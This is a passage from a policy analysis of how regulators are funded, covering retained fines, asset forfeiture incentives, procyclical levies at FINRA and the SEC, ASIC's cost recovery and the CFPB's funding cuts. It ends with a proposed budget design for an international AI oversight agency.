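The PCAOB has to spend its penalties on scholarships for accounting students, and Congress must authorise the spending in advance. In July 2026 the PCAOB announced 677 awards of $15,000 each and said it had given out nearly $53 million since 2011 (PCAOB, 2026). It had imposed about $112 million in penalties by the end of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research. Spending the money on scholarships keeps it out of the PCAOB's budget, though it also helps train recruits for the profession that paid the fines.

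The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices American lenders and other consumer finance companies, puts penalties into a fund for victims. The fund pools penalties from every case, so it can compensate people even when the company that harmed them can't pay. According to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026), the bureau had collected $3.75 billion in penalties by September 2025 and set aside $61.6 million, less than 2%, for administration. Customers of one credit repair business, Lexington Law, received $1.83 billion in fiscal 2025 and still had $694 million of uncompensated losses. An official who wants to pay them in full needs to collect more penalties from some company, but the money would go to people who suffered losses.

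If penalty money remains after paying victims, the CFPB may spend it on consumer education. In 2025 its new leadership proposed to end this. The *Consumer Financial Civil Penalty Fund Rule Amendment* (2025) warned of incentives to bring cases "for the purpose of aggrandizing the operational scope of the agency." The logic is sound, but the bureau had allocated only $28.8 million to education, all of it by 2016, compared with $3.64 billion for victims. A coalition of consumer and labour groups opposed the proposal (NCLC, 2025). As of July 2026, the rule still allowed education spending.

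The CFPB's collections also show that the rule on fines explains little by itself. The bureau collected $175.7 million in fiscal 2025, more than 95% of it by the end of January 2025, within days of President Trump taking office. The bureau had new leaders for the rest of the year, though the fund's rules stayed the same.

### What happened when police could keep the proceeds

The best evidence that agencies enforce the law differently when they keep the money comes from American police. Under civil asset forfeiture, police can seize property they link to a crime, often without convicting its owner. How much of the proceeds they keep depends on state law and on whether they worked with federal agencies.

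*Entrepreneurial Police and Drug Enforcement Policy* (Mast, Benson and Rasmussen, 2000) compared police forces under different state laws. Where police could keep seized assets, the share of arrests that were for drugs was about 20% higher than elsewhere, and the drug arrest rate was about 18% higher. The study adjusted for other differences between places, but states with a serious drug problem might have both passed such laws and made more drug arrests.

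Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, studied a 1984 change in federal law that let local police receive up to 80% of the proceeds from joint operations with federal agencies. The change mattered most in states that had let police keep little of what they seized, so they compared those states with others before and after it. Drug arrests rose by about 37% and crime fell by about 17%. Traffic deaths also rose, probably because police spent less time on drunk drivers. The money seems to have led to some useful policing at the expense of work that raised no revenue.

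Legislators can weaken the incentive by taking the money back. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007) found that local governments cut their other police funding when seizures rose, and that police responded to what they could keep after these cuts. The FCA's discount works similarly, because the FCA's budget stays the same however much it keeps in fines.

Other studies suggest that the harm is uneven. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) found that where officials could easily keep forfeited property, drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people rose with local budget deficits, but drug arrests of white people did not. Goldstein, Sances and You (2020) found that police in cities more dependent on fines and fees solved a smaller share of violent and property crimes. The link for violent crime was stronger in small cities, where the same officers are more likely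 to handle both traffic stops and serious investigations.

### From roadside stops to large companies

These effect sizes probably don't apply to regulators of large companies. A police officer can decide many times a day whom to stop, a search takes little effort, and the owner of a seized car may not be able to afford a lawyer. A case against a bank can take years, and the bank will contest weak evidence. The officials who open the case may have left before the regulator receives any money.

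The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to regulators. Like the police, a regulator with limited staff has to choose between cases, and the police studies suggest it would move staff towards those that bring in fines. It might also prefer small firms that settle quickly to large ones that fight. Specialisation offers some protection, because a safety engineer cannot easily switch to collecting fines for late paperwork.

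Fines matter more to a regulator's budget than seizures do to a police force's, since a single seizure rarely changes a police budget much. The penalties that the PCAOB imposed in 2024 would have covered about a tenth of its 2026 budget, and one case accounted for most of them.

### The case for keeping some of the money

If all fines went to the Treasury, the FCA would have to charge law-abiding firms the full cost of pursuing the others. For this reason, the British government let regulators keep deducting enforcement costs from fines when it changed the rule in 2012, according to Pinsent Masons' *Financial services regulators can only keep money from fines to cover costs*. The resulting discount on fees can be large for firms in sectors that cause a lot of enforcement work. For 2026/27, the FCA lists discounts of 28.8% for portfolio managers and 11.7% for deposit takers.

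This argument supports keeping enough to cover costs, but no more. It also doesn't require the regulator to spend the money itself, since a discount protects compliant firms just as well.

A second argument for letting regulators keep fines is that a regulator without the money for a long court case will settle for too little. Retained fines are a poor solution because they arrive after the regulator has won. It needs the money beforehand, from a reserve or a budget that allows for litigation. Fines could refill such a reserve, provided the refill stopped at a fixed limit.

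### Fines larger than the agency

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, the maximum is 7% or €35 million, and national authorities usually impose the fine. The table compares these limits with an AI agency's budget of $100 million a year, which is within Curl's range for enforcing standards.

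| Developer's turnover | 3% fine | 7% fine | 3% fine, in years of the agency's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $30m | $70m | 0.3 |
| $30bn | $900m | $2.1bn | 9 |
| $400bn | $12bn | $28bn | 120 |

Most fines would be far below the maximum of 3% of turnover. But even a tenth of that maximum would bring in $90 million from the developer with $30 billion of turnover, almost enough to run the agency for a year.

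If the agency kept the fines it imposed, they would affect its budget far more than the industry's growth would. Suppose four equal developers together earn $100 billion a year and fund the agency through a 0.1% levy on revenue. A ruling that cost one of them a tenth of its revenue would cost the agency $2.5 million a year. A fine of 3% of that developer's annual revenue would bring in $750 million, 300 times as much. The agency would no longer have a financial reason to go easy on developers, but it would have a strong one to prefer a violation it could fine over a quiet delay that kept a dangerous model from being released.

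Britain's rule before 2012 would cause just as much trouble with so few payers. If the $750 million went to the other three developers, each would gain $250 million from a rival's fine, ten times its annual levy. That would give them good reason to report real violations, but also to exaggerate minor ones. If the amount shared were instead capped at enforcement costs, as it is at the FCA, and those costs were $10 million, each would save about $3.3 million, too little to matter to companies of that size.

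The remaining $740 million would go to someone else. The European Commission's fines normally go into the EU's general budget, so its AI Office has no direct stake in them. This doesn't prevent suspicion, because most of the largest developers are American, and President Trump has called EU fines on American technology companies a form of taxation. An international agency has no higher treasury to receive its fines. If it shared them among member states, governments without a major developer would gain from harsh penalties, while the United States and China would have another reason to resist them.

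A victims' fund like the CFPB's would avoid that dispute when an AI system had harmed identifiable people. It would be less useful when a developer hid a failed safety test, since there might be no victims yet. The agency could hold the money for victims of later accidents, but only if its members agreed in advance that it could never use the fund for its own costs.

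## Budgets that rise in booms and fall in downturns

A regulator that cannot keep its fines depends on levies or appropriations, and either can run short at a bad time. A rate-first levy is procyclical, bringing in more money in booms and less in downturns. Risks often build up during a boom, when the regulator can afford more inspectors but firms, investors and politicians have little patience for warnings. After a crash, the regulator has failures to investigate but less money for the work. A budget-first levy keeps the total steady, but struggling firms then pay a higher rate and press for cuts. When nuclear plants close, for example, the remaining plants pay a higher rate.

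In the OECD survey, fee-funded regulators named a downturn in their sector, or weak finances at the companies in it, as the main threat to their funding. Some lost income during the Covid-19 pandemic, and some tax-funded regulators lost funding that governments moved to the pandemic response.

### FINRA before and after the 2008 crash

American brokers' revenue fell by 38.7% in 2008, from $474 billion to $291 billion, according to *US Securities Industry Financial Results Full Year 2008* (2017) by SIFMA, the brokers' trade association. In August 2007, before this fall, FINRA paid its members $178.3 million, or $35,000 each, to share the savings it expected from the merger that created it.

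FINRA's investments lost value before its fee income fell. FINRA's *2008 Year in Review and Annual Financial Report* (2009) puts operating revenue at $779 million, about 2% more than in 2007 after adjusting for the merger. The gross income assessment was still based on member firms' 2007 revenue, and heavy trading during the crisis raised income from the trading activity fee. But FINRA's investments lost 26.5% of their value, or about $568 million, which wiped out almost all the gains of the previous four years. In late September, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, FINRA announced a programme that paid staff to retire early.

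In 2009, FINRA's income from the gross income assessment fell by about 37%, or nearly $100 million, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (2009). The 100 firms that paid the most accounted for almost $95 million of the drop, because the largest had lost heavily on their investments. FINRA's other fees held up better, so its total regulatory revenue fell by only 16%, from $454 million to $383 million. The number of registered people it oversaw fell by 1%.

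FINRA drew on its reserves in both years and cut more than $70 million of spending that did not directly affect regulation. It then asked the SEC for permission to double the personnel assessment and to introduce the three-year averaging that still keeps larger firms' bills up when their revenue falls. Of the 745 letters the SEC received, 735 called the doubling unreasonable and 727 said FINRA should have prepared for the downturn. Most were copies of a single form letter. The SEC approved the changes anyway because it thought it was especially important for FINRA to have enough money when markets were in turmoil.

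The brokers had a point about preparation, since the 2007 payment alone would have covered the 2009 drop in the gross income assessment almost twice over. Their protest also shows that a budget-first regulator can expect opposition when it raises rates in a recession. The protest failed partly because the SEC, which had to approve the increase, did not answer to the brokers.

FINRA lost another $84 million in 2011, when trading was weak and its investments earned little, according to Fox Business' *FINRA Reports $84M Fiscal Year Loss*. Later in the decade it drew on its savings to avoid raising fees, and InvestmentNews' *Finra suffers net $68.7 million loss despite increased revenue, decreased expenses* reports that 2019 was the sixth year in a row without an increase. Investment returns had more than covered the shortfall over the previous five years, but a regulator that depends on rising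 markets to pay its staff is still vulnerable to a crash.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) sets a target of at least one year's spending for the reserves, which originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market. The board may use them to cover losses, put off fee increases or improve markets. Because these purposes are so broad, the board can spend reserves in good years that it may need in a later downturn.

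### How large a reserve would need to be

Take the regulator from the first example, which raises $100 million a year through a 1% levy on $10 billion of revenue. Revenue then falls by 40%, much as brokers' revenue did in 2008, and stays at $6 billion for three years. The levy now yields $60 million a year, so:

reserve needed = 3 × ($100m − $60m) = $120m

Without a reserve, the regulator would have to raise the rate to 1.67%, as it would if a firm with 40% of the levy base left. It could also combine a reserve with a rate increase, or average firms' bills as FINRA does.

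| How the regulator keeps spending $100m | Reserve needed | Rate during the downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve alone | $120m | 1% |
| Half reserve, half higher rate | $60m | 1.33% |
| FINRA's averaging rule, plus a reserve | $55m | 1.44%, falling to 1.27% |
| Higher rate alone | None | 1.67% |

Under the averaging rule, a firm whose bill would otherwise drop from $100,000 to $60,000 pays $86,700 in the first year, $82,200 in the second and $76,300 in the third. This gradual decline gives the regulator time to cut costs or find other money. But the firm's bill is based partly on profits it no longer makes, and the rule doesn't set any money aside during the boom.

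A reserve of one year's spending, which is FINRA's target, would last this regulator two and a half years. Even $120 million could be too little. If the reserve lost 26.5% at the start of the downturn, as FINRA's did, the regulator would need to have saved $163 million. If the need to investigate failures also raised its costs by 10%, it would need $204 million. Keeping the reserve in cash or short-term government debt would avoid most of the investment loss but earn lower returns.

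How fast spending grows during a boom matters as much as the size of the reserve. In the next table, the levy's yield starts at $100 million, grows by 20% a year for three years to $172.8 million, and then falls by 40% to $103.7 million.

| Yearly growth in spending | Spending at the peak | Saved during the boom | Yearly gap after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $172.8m | Nothing | $69.1m |
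| 10% | $133.1m | $72.7m | $29.4m |
| 0% | $100m | $136.8m | None |

The regulator that spent everything has to cut its budget by 40% in a year. The one that let spending grow by 10% a year can maintain its spending for about two and a half years. Holding spending flat gives the best result in the table, but a growing industry needs more inspectors, and a regulator that doesn't hire them might miss the problems that cause the crash.

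### Appropriations follow a different cycle

In the 1990s Congress did not raise the SEC's budget as fast as the securities market grew. According to Seligman's *Self-Funding for the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004), the value of securities registered for sale grew by 165% from 1993 to 2000, from $868 billion to $2.3 trillion. The SEC's budget grew by 51% and its staff by 5%. Yet in 2001 the agency sent the Treasury $2.06 billion in fees, more than five times its budget.

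About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, many of them for better pay. In fiscal 2001 the agency fully reviewed only 16% of the annual reports companies filed. It had last reviewed Enron's in 1997, and only partially. Seligman argues that political support for securities regulation tends to weaken when share prices rise, which is when a well-staffed SEC could do most to deter fraud.

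The same thing happened before the next crash. The SEC's budget was flat or falling between fiscal 2005 and 2007, and its staff shrank by 10%, according to InvestmentNews' *Schapiro*. Its chairman still told Congress that $905.3 million would be enough for 2008, although the SEC had fewer staff than in 2005, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC chief missed the boat at budget hearing*. ThinkAdvisor's *Panel Reviews SEC Budget* (2009) quotes the head of the House subcommittee that oversaw the agency's budget: "They were the first agency we ever met that just didn't want more resources." Niskanen's theory that officials maximize their budgets predicts that the SEC's leaders would have asked for more.

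The SEC's budget requests grew quickly after the crash. Its budget was $943 million in 2009. *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Financial Services and General Government* (Schapiro, 2010) supported a request for $1.258 billion for 2011, and *Testimony on the President's FY 2012 Budget Request for the SEC* (Schapiro, 2011) supported one for $1.407 billion, 49% above the 2009 budget. But staff numbers had only just returned to their 2005 level by 2011, and many Republicans in Congress opposed further increases because the SEC had failed to catch Madoff. A regulator's failure can therefore be used to argue for either a larger or a smaller budget.

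Appropriations thus left the SEC short of money in the boom and offered it more after the damage was done. A rate-first levy does roughly the reverse, so it seems better suited to prevention, provided the regulator uses the money for inspections and saves some of it.

Hamilton (2011) describes a proposal to let the SEC set its own budget, as federal bank supervisors do, so that it could hire quickly in a crisis and plan several years ahead. This would remove a funding delay, but a fee-funded regulator can still be lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision was.

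### Enforcement does not simply follow the money

The SEC brought more enforcement cases during the 1990s, though its budget would have suggested fewer. Seligman found that it started an average of 489 a year between 1994 and 2001, up from 359 between 1990 and 1993. The agency protected enforcement while its routine reviews of company filings fell behind.

In the following decade, the SEC's total penalties fell before the crash, dropping 84% from $1.59 billion in fiscal 2005 to $256 million in fiscal 2008, according to GAO. Tight budgets may have contributed, but the SEC also changed its policy on penalties for companies in 2006 and 2007, and a few large cases can change the total substantially, as at FINRA.

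FINRA's fines moved in the opposite direction to its income. They fell by 46% in 2008, while operating revenue was still rising slightly. They almost doubled to about $50 million in 2009, as fee income fell, according to Sutherland Asbill & Brennan's *Sutherland Issues Annual Review of FINRA*. A crash exposes misconduct that rising prices had hidden, so a regulator can have more cases to bring just as it has less money. A high number of cases after a crash may therefore reflect weak inspections before it.

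### Coffee's cycle of reform and retreat

Political support for strict rules also rises and falls. The American law professor John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Like Stigler, he expects that in normal times a well-organised industry will influence the rules more than the public does. A crisis makes voters angry enough for politicians to pass reforms over the industry's objections. Once the anger fades, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators then write weaker rules and enforce them less, and eventually Congress loosens the law.

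Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the pattern to the British South Sea Bubble of 1720. His main recent example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required regulators to curb bonuses that encouraged bankers to take dangerous risks. Regulators drafted rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but had adopted neither by 2018. That year Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest oversight, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee accepts that $50 billion was probably too low, but notes that the new threshold would have excluded Countrywide.

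As Coffee acknowledges, some loosening corrects mistakes made in a hurry, so a retreat after a crisis does not prove that the industry has captured its regulators. The speed of the retreat also varies. The main American securities laws of the 1930s lasted about fifty years before they were seriously eroded, while Dodd-Frank lasted only a few. Coffee saw no similar retreat in Europe by 2018. He suggests that reform and repeal are both slower there because no single party can win control of the European Union's institutions, but he allows that Europe may have been at an earlier point in the cycle. If he is right about the institutions, it would also be hard to create or weaken an international AI agency quickly.

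Coffee's remedy is a permanent watchdog that would publicly criticise weak rules. Its members would choose their own successors, and financial firms would fund it through compulsory charges, as they fund FINRA. These charges would protect it from annual budget fights but, as FINRA's experience in 2009 shows, would not protect it from a downturn unless it also had a reserve or could raise its rates.

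### What an AI downturn would leave behind

If AI companies disappointed their investors, their revenue and chip purchases could fall quickly. But the models they had already trained would still exist, and most of their data centres would still work. Nobody could recall models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, were already public. An agency's work would therefore shrink less than its income.

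The gap would be especially large under a levy on new chips. Suppose companies buy 1 million AI chips a year and use each for five years, so 5 million are in use. If purchases fell by 40% and stayed at that level, the levy's revenue would immediately fall by 40%, but the number of chips in use would fall by only 8% in the first year and 24% after three. Cheap second-hand chips might also let new companies train models, so the agency could have more developers to oversee.

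An agency might spend $50 million a year testing new models, $30 million inspecting data centres and $20 million on incidents and the security of existing models. If the industry's revenue and the number of new models both fell by 40%, testing would cost $30 million, but the other work would still cost $50 million. The agency would need $80 million and collect only $60 million under a rate-first levy. Bankruptcies could widen the gap, because the agency would have to check who was buying a failed developer's models and whether its security staff had left.

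Budget-first funding would avoid the shortfall, but with few payers the rate could rise steeply. Suppose the four equal developers in the earlier example pay 0.1% of their combined revenue of $100 billion to fund an agency with a set budget of $100 million. If that revenue fell to $60 billion and one developer then closed without its rivals gaining its customers, the remaining revenue would be $45 billion and the rate would have to rise to 0.22%. The three remaining developers could probably afford that, but they would have good reason to ask governments for a smaller agency, and governments worried about losing another developer might agree.

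An AI downturn might not bring regulators the political support that a banking crash does. When banks fail, voters lose savings and jobs, and attention turns to the regulators that missed the problem. If AI companies failed only because they had spent too much, many people would conclude that the technology had been overrated and needed less oversight. The agency could then lose its levy income and its political support in the same year, while the most capable models were still in use.

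## Separating an international AI agency's budget from the size of the industry

An AI agency's own decisions could reduce its income, just as a downturn could. Suppose the agency is funded by a fixed charge per unit of computing power and can limit how much computing power companies use to train models. The more strictly it limits training, the less it earns. Budget-first funding removes this conflict, but it gives whoever decides the budget power over the agency.

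### What a one-year pause would cost

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data from a research group, includes an October 2026 estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a levy on newly sold computing power raises $500 million in its starting year and this growth continues, its yield after t years is:

yield = $500m × 2.5^t

After three years the same rate brings in $7.8 billion. Suppose that in year 2 the agency bans larger training runs for a year, companies buy only as much computing power as they did in year 1, and growth then resumes at the old pace.

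| Year | Rate-first income, no pause | Rate-first income, pause in year 2 | Budget-first income in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| 1 | $1,250m | $1,250m | $500m |
| 2 | $3,125m | $1,250m | $500m |
| 3 | $7,813m | $3,125m | $500m |

The pause costs the rate-first agency $1.9 billion in year 2 and $4.7 billion in year 3, a total of 13 times its starting budget. A milder limit that slowed growth to twofold for that one year would cost it $625 million in year 2, which is still more than its starting budget.

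Real losses might be smaller, since companies would probably keep buying chips to run the models they already had. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that it was roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees weak signs of a further slowdown since 2024. But even at 1.5-fold a year, the levy's revenue would more than triple in three years. This pause would cut the agency's income by 60%, whereas a lenient ruling for one firm usually changes a regulator's income by a fraction of a percent.

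Under budget-first funding, the pause changes only the rate companies pay. In year 2 they would pay 16% of the original rate without a pause and 40% with one, but either way they would pay $500 million in total.

### Which link each safeguard breaks

Money can bias the agency only if industry growth raises its income, its leaders value that income, and their decisions can affect it. Most safeguards address the first condition by preventing industry growth from raising the agency's income.

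| Safeguard | Link it breaks or weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate body approves the budget | Growth raises income | That body can starve the agency |
| Rate recalculated every year | Growth raises income | Forecasts go wrong and rates swing |
| Actual costs charged afterwards | Growth raises income | Money arrives late |
| Cap and floor on income | Growth raises income, outside the band | Somebody has to guarantee the floor |
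| Surplus returned or sent elsewhere | Growth raises income | Whoever receives it may want growth |
| Multi-year budget | Decisions affect income, until renewal | Spending falls behind the work |
| Separate collector | Payers can put pressure on the agency | The collector can hold up the money |
| Limit on any one payer's share | Payers can put pressure on the agency | Smaller firms pay a higher rate |
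| Part-funding by states | Growth raises income, but less | Governments gain influence |

None of these safeguards stops leaders from wanting a larger budget. A fixed salary and a single term would reduce the personal reward for expanding the agency, but anyone who wanted to run an important agency would still have a reason to expand it.

### Who decides budgets

In the OECD survey, 91% of regulators submitted their costs to a legislature or another budget authority for approval before each budget cycle. The OECD's summary reports that five in six regulators took part in discussing their appropriation or setting their fee.

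The budget authority could change the approved budgets of more than a quarter of regulators without the legislature's oversight, and about a third of regulators could face new spending controls that the legislature had not approved. About three-quarters of regulators received an explanation of the budget decision, and for 62% of regulators the explanation was public. The survey did not test whether any of these arrangements made regulators stricter.

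The OECD advises against letting regulators set their own cost-recovery fees without arm's-length oversight, but it also sees a problem when ministers set the fees and the government owns part of the industry. An international AI agency's member governments would have a similar conflict of interest if they owned shares in AI developers or relied on them for economic growth and military power. At a minimum, the people who approve the agency's budget should therefore not be the same people who vote on limits to AI training.

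### US securities transaction fees

American stock exchanges pay the SEC a fee on the value of the securities sold on them. Each year the SEC has to set the rate so that the fees add up to the sum Congress has appropriated:

rate = (appropriation − fees already collected) / forecast sales for the rest of the year

The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) divides an appropriation of $2.149 billion by $104.1 trillion of expected sales to get a fee of $20.60 per $1 million of sales. As with the FCA's fees, the budget is set first and the fee rate is calculated from it.

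Congress did not always match the SEC's fees to its budget. Around 2000 the SEC collected several times its budget in fees, and Congress could use the surplus for other programmes, according to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002). The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, complained in *ICI Applauds Introduction of House Bill to Reduce SEC Fees* (2001) that investors had overpaid by nearly $9.2 billion since 1990. Congress cut the fees in 2002 and gave the SEC yearly collection targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*, the change would reduce projected collections over the following decade from $30.1 billion to $15.1 billion.

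The present method keeps the total steady, but the rate can change sharply. Exchanges paid $27.80 per $1 million of sales until May 13, 2025. The SEC expected to have collected its whole appropriation for the year by then, so it set the rate at zero (SEC (2025)). Congress did not pass the next appropriation until February 2026, and a new rate takes 60 days to come into force. Exchanges therefore paid nothing until April 4, 2026, when the rate rose to $20.60 (SEC (2026)). The SEC had to collect the full year's amount from sales between April and August. If it had charged all sales from September 2025 to August 2026, the rate would have been about $8.40.

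An AI agency would find forecasting harder than the SEC does. The SEC projects sales from ten years of monthly data, but nobody has a decade of experience with a base that more than doubles every year. The agency's own decisions could also make its forecast wrong. If it set its rate assuming sales would grow 2.5-fold and then ordered a pause that kept them flat, it would collect $200 million instead of $500 million that year. The agency would therefore still have a financial stake in growth within each year even if it recalculated the rate annually, unless it could correct the rate midyear, as the SEC must in some circumstances.

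### Australia's bill after the event

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, avoids forecasts by charging firms for what it actually spent. The government sets ASIC's budget, according to the agency's *How the industry funding model works*. After the financial year ends in June, ASIC uses staff timesheets to work out what it spent on each of 52 groups of firms. It then divides each group's costs among its firms, either equally or by a measure of business activity.

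In 2024–25 ASIC spent A$337.6 million and could recover A$334.2 million, so it added the A$3.4 million shortfall to the next year's costs. It also carries forward any excess income. Some large enforcement cases could sharply increase a group's bill, so ASIC spreads the costs of its special enforcement account using a three-year average of each group's cases.

Under this method, a pause in the middle of the year cannot reduce what a regulator recovers for its work, but the money arrives late. According to ASIC's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*, firms will receive their bills for 2025–26 between January and March 2027 and have to pay in April, 21 months after 2025–26 began. The Australian government can finance the work in the meantime, but an international agency would need a large advance from its members.

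Firms are also liable for a year's regulation before they know what it will cost. ASIC expected its levy-funded costs to rise by 19% in 2025–26, to A$400.5 million, but it finalises the figures after the year is over. Licensed firms also pay for ASIC's pursuit of unlicensed ones. Under the same rule, an AI agency would charge registered developers for the search for hidden data centres. The developers would have some reason to complain, but they would also have a reason to report any hidden centres they knew about.

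### Limits, surpluses and collection

A ceiling on the agency's total income would soon take effect in an industry that grows this fast. With a floor of $400 million and a ceiling of $600 million, the $500 million levy would reach the ceiling in less than three months. By year 3, the amount the levy would raise without the ceiling would have to fall by more than 92% before the agency lost any income. A ceiling on the levy's rate, by contrast, would let income fall with the industry once the rate reached that ceiling. The limit on the annual fee per US reactor would have this effect if enough plants closed.

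If the rate stayed fixed while the ceiling held, the levy would produce a surplus of $7.2 billion in year 3. Returning the surplus to the payers would do little harm, but sending it to governments would give them a much larger stake in AI's growth than the agency ever had. Smaller diversions of this kind are common. In the OECD survey, 38% of fee-funded regulators said that fee income could go outside their budgets, usually to the central government.

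A multi-year budget makes it harder to punish the agency for a single decision, but few regulators have one, and some of these budgets are only partly fixed. Peru approves three-year programmes for its regulators, but only the first year's figures are final. A longer budget can also make each renewal more important, as it does in the FDA's negotiations with drug companies every five years.

A regulator that collects its own levy may have to bargain with the companies it supervises. Albania's water regulator meets the heads of utilities that have not paid and agrees terms with them, because going to court takes so long. Three in four fee-funded regulators in the survey collected their own fees, while a ministry or another government body collected them for 17%. In Belgium, a government body took over collection from the energy regulator in 2022. Before then, the regulator set the charge per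 unit of energy, within yearly totals fixed by royal decree, and network operators passed the money on to it.

### Spreading the bill

Having someone else collect the money does not help much if a few companies pay most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Under a levy proportional to computing power, each of them would therefore pay about 14% of the total on average.

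Suppose the agency limited each payer to 10% of the total bill. If the five companies were equal in size, they would pay half, and the companies with the other 29% of computing power would pay the rest. The smaller companies would then pay almost two and a half times as much per unit of computing power as the five. A 10% limit also needs at least ten payers, so it could not work for a levy on four developers. The agency could add payers by charging businesses that use AI, though this would have the drawbacks of charging audit clients, or it could ask states to make up the difference.

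Funding from states also carries risks. In the OECD survey, 41% of regulators with mixed funding said they had been short of money at some point in the previous five years, a considerably higher share than among regulators with a single source of funding, though the OECD warns that mixed funding may not be the cause. For an AI agency, how states split their contribution would matter more. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. If states paid in proportion to computing power, as Curl's proposal would allow, the United States would provide almost three-quarters of the states' contribution.

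### How a protected budget was cut

Congress designed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's budget so that neither lenders nor annual votes would control it. Each quarter, the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for what the bureau needs, up to a yearly limit. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025) gives the original limit as 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or $598 million, adjusted after 2013 for growth in government pay. By 2025 the limit had reached $823 million, and growth in lending had no effect on it.

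In July 2025 Congress lowered the formula's percentage from 12% to 6.5%, which cut the limit by almost half, to $446 million. The House had voted for 5%, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had proposed zero. Senators who opposed the cut tried to remove it but fell short of the three-fifths majority needed to overcome a procedural objection. The formula had spared the bureau yearly budget fights, but it also let the bureau's opponents make a cut this large by changing one number.

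The cut probably mattered little at first, because the Trump administration already planned to shrink the bureau substantially, as Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025) point out in *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, could also shrink it by not requesting money. In November 2025 government lawyers supported him by arguing that the Federal Reserve, while running at a loss, had no "combined earnings" to give the bureau. A federal judge called this a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025).

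In March 2026 a second judge ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds, with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). In September a third judge ruled the refusal unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). By then the administration had suspended the policy, which had "almost shuttered" the bureau (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*). The courts protected the money the law still allowed but could not restore the old limit. In July Vought was still urging Congress to restrict the bureau's funding further (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*).

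An AI agency could close one of these gaps by receiving its money automatically, without its head having to request it. The other is harder to close. The agency's members could put the formula in a treaty and require a large majority to change it, but an increase would then need the same majority.

### A worked design

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international AI agency that would set safety standards, monitor and inspect developers, and share access to AI and its benefits. The design below pays for standards and inspections. Benefit-sharing would have a separate budget, so that inspections would not lose money if a donor lost interest in benefit-sharing.

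| Element | Rule | First-year figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Approved for three years: $500m, $600m, $700m | $500m |
| States' share | 40%, with no state paying more than 22% of it | $200m, at most $44m each |
| Companies' share | 60%, divided by the AI computing power each owns | $300m |
| Limit per company | 10% of the total budget | $50m |
| Payment | A separate treasury collects the money and pays it out automatically | $125m a quarter |
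| Reserve | For unpaid bills | $100m |

A budget committee of member states would approve the total budget but take no part in decisions about developers. Cutting the budget within the three years would require a vote of two-thirds of all members. If the number of advanced models, large data centres or incidents grew faster than expected, the committee could raise the budget by up to 20% in any year.

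The treasury would divide the companies' share according to their computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses this unit to compare chips with Nvidia's H100 by how many operations each can perform, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The five largest owners would together owe about $213 million, or $43 million each on average. A company with a quarter of all AI computing power would owe $75 million, but the limit would reduce its bill to $50 million, and the other companies would share the remaining $25 million.

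The treasury would bill companies for fixed sums based on their computing power in the previous year. It would not need to forecast sales as the SEC does, because it would have far fewer payers and would not charge for each transaction. After each year, it would compare the budget with actual costs and adjust the next bills, as ASIC does, so companies would get any surplus back. Fines would not fund the budget.

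With this design, the agency would have $600 million in its second year whether it let training grow or paused it. If the largest possible corporate payer and the largest state both stopped paying, the agency would lose $94 million in the first year, which the reserve could cover until the next bills went out.

### Objections to the design

The approved budget might be far too small by the third year, as the SEC's was by the end of the 1990s. In a companion to its report on SEC fees, GAO found that investment companies' filings more than doubled in that decade, while the staff who handled them increased by 9%. The number of investigations still open at the end of the year rose by 77%. Firms waited longer for decisions, and one application took more than five years. GAO accepted that staff need not grow as fast as workload, but the gap was too wide to be explained by greater efficiency.

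If the cost of proper inspections grew by 50% a year, the AI agency would need $1,125 million in its third year. Even with the 20% supplement, it would have only $840 million, about a quarter less. It might then delay decisions, or approve models without examining them properly. The OECD also warns that regulators who rely on repeated supplements may end up with a "hiring treadmill" of temporary staff. Tying the budget automatically to the number of advanced models would cover the shortfall, but the agency would get more money by letting companies train more of them. For that reason, the design leaves the decision to a committee, which could get it wrong.

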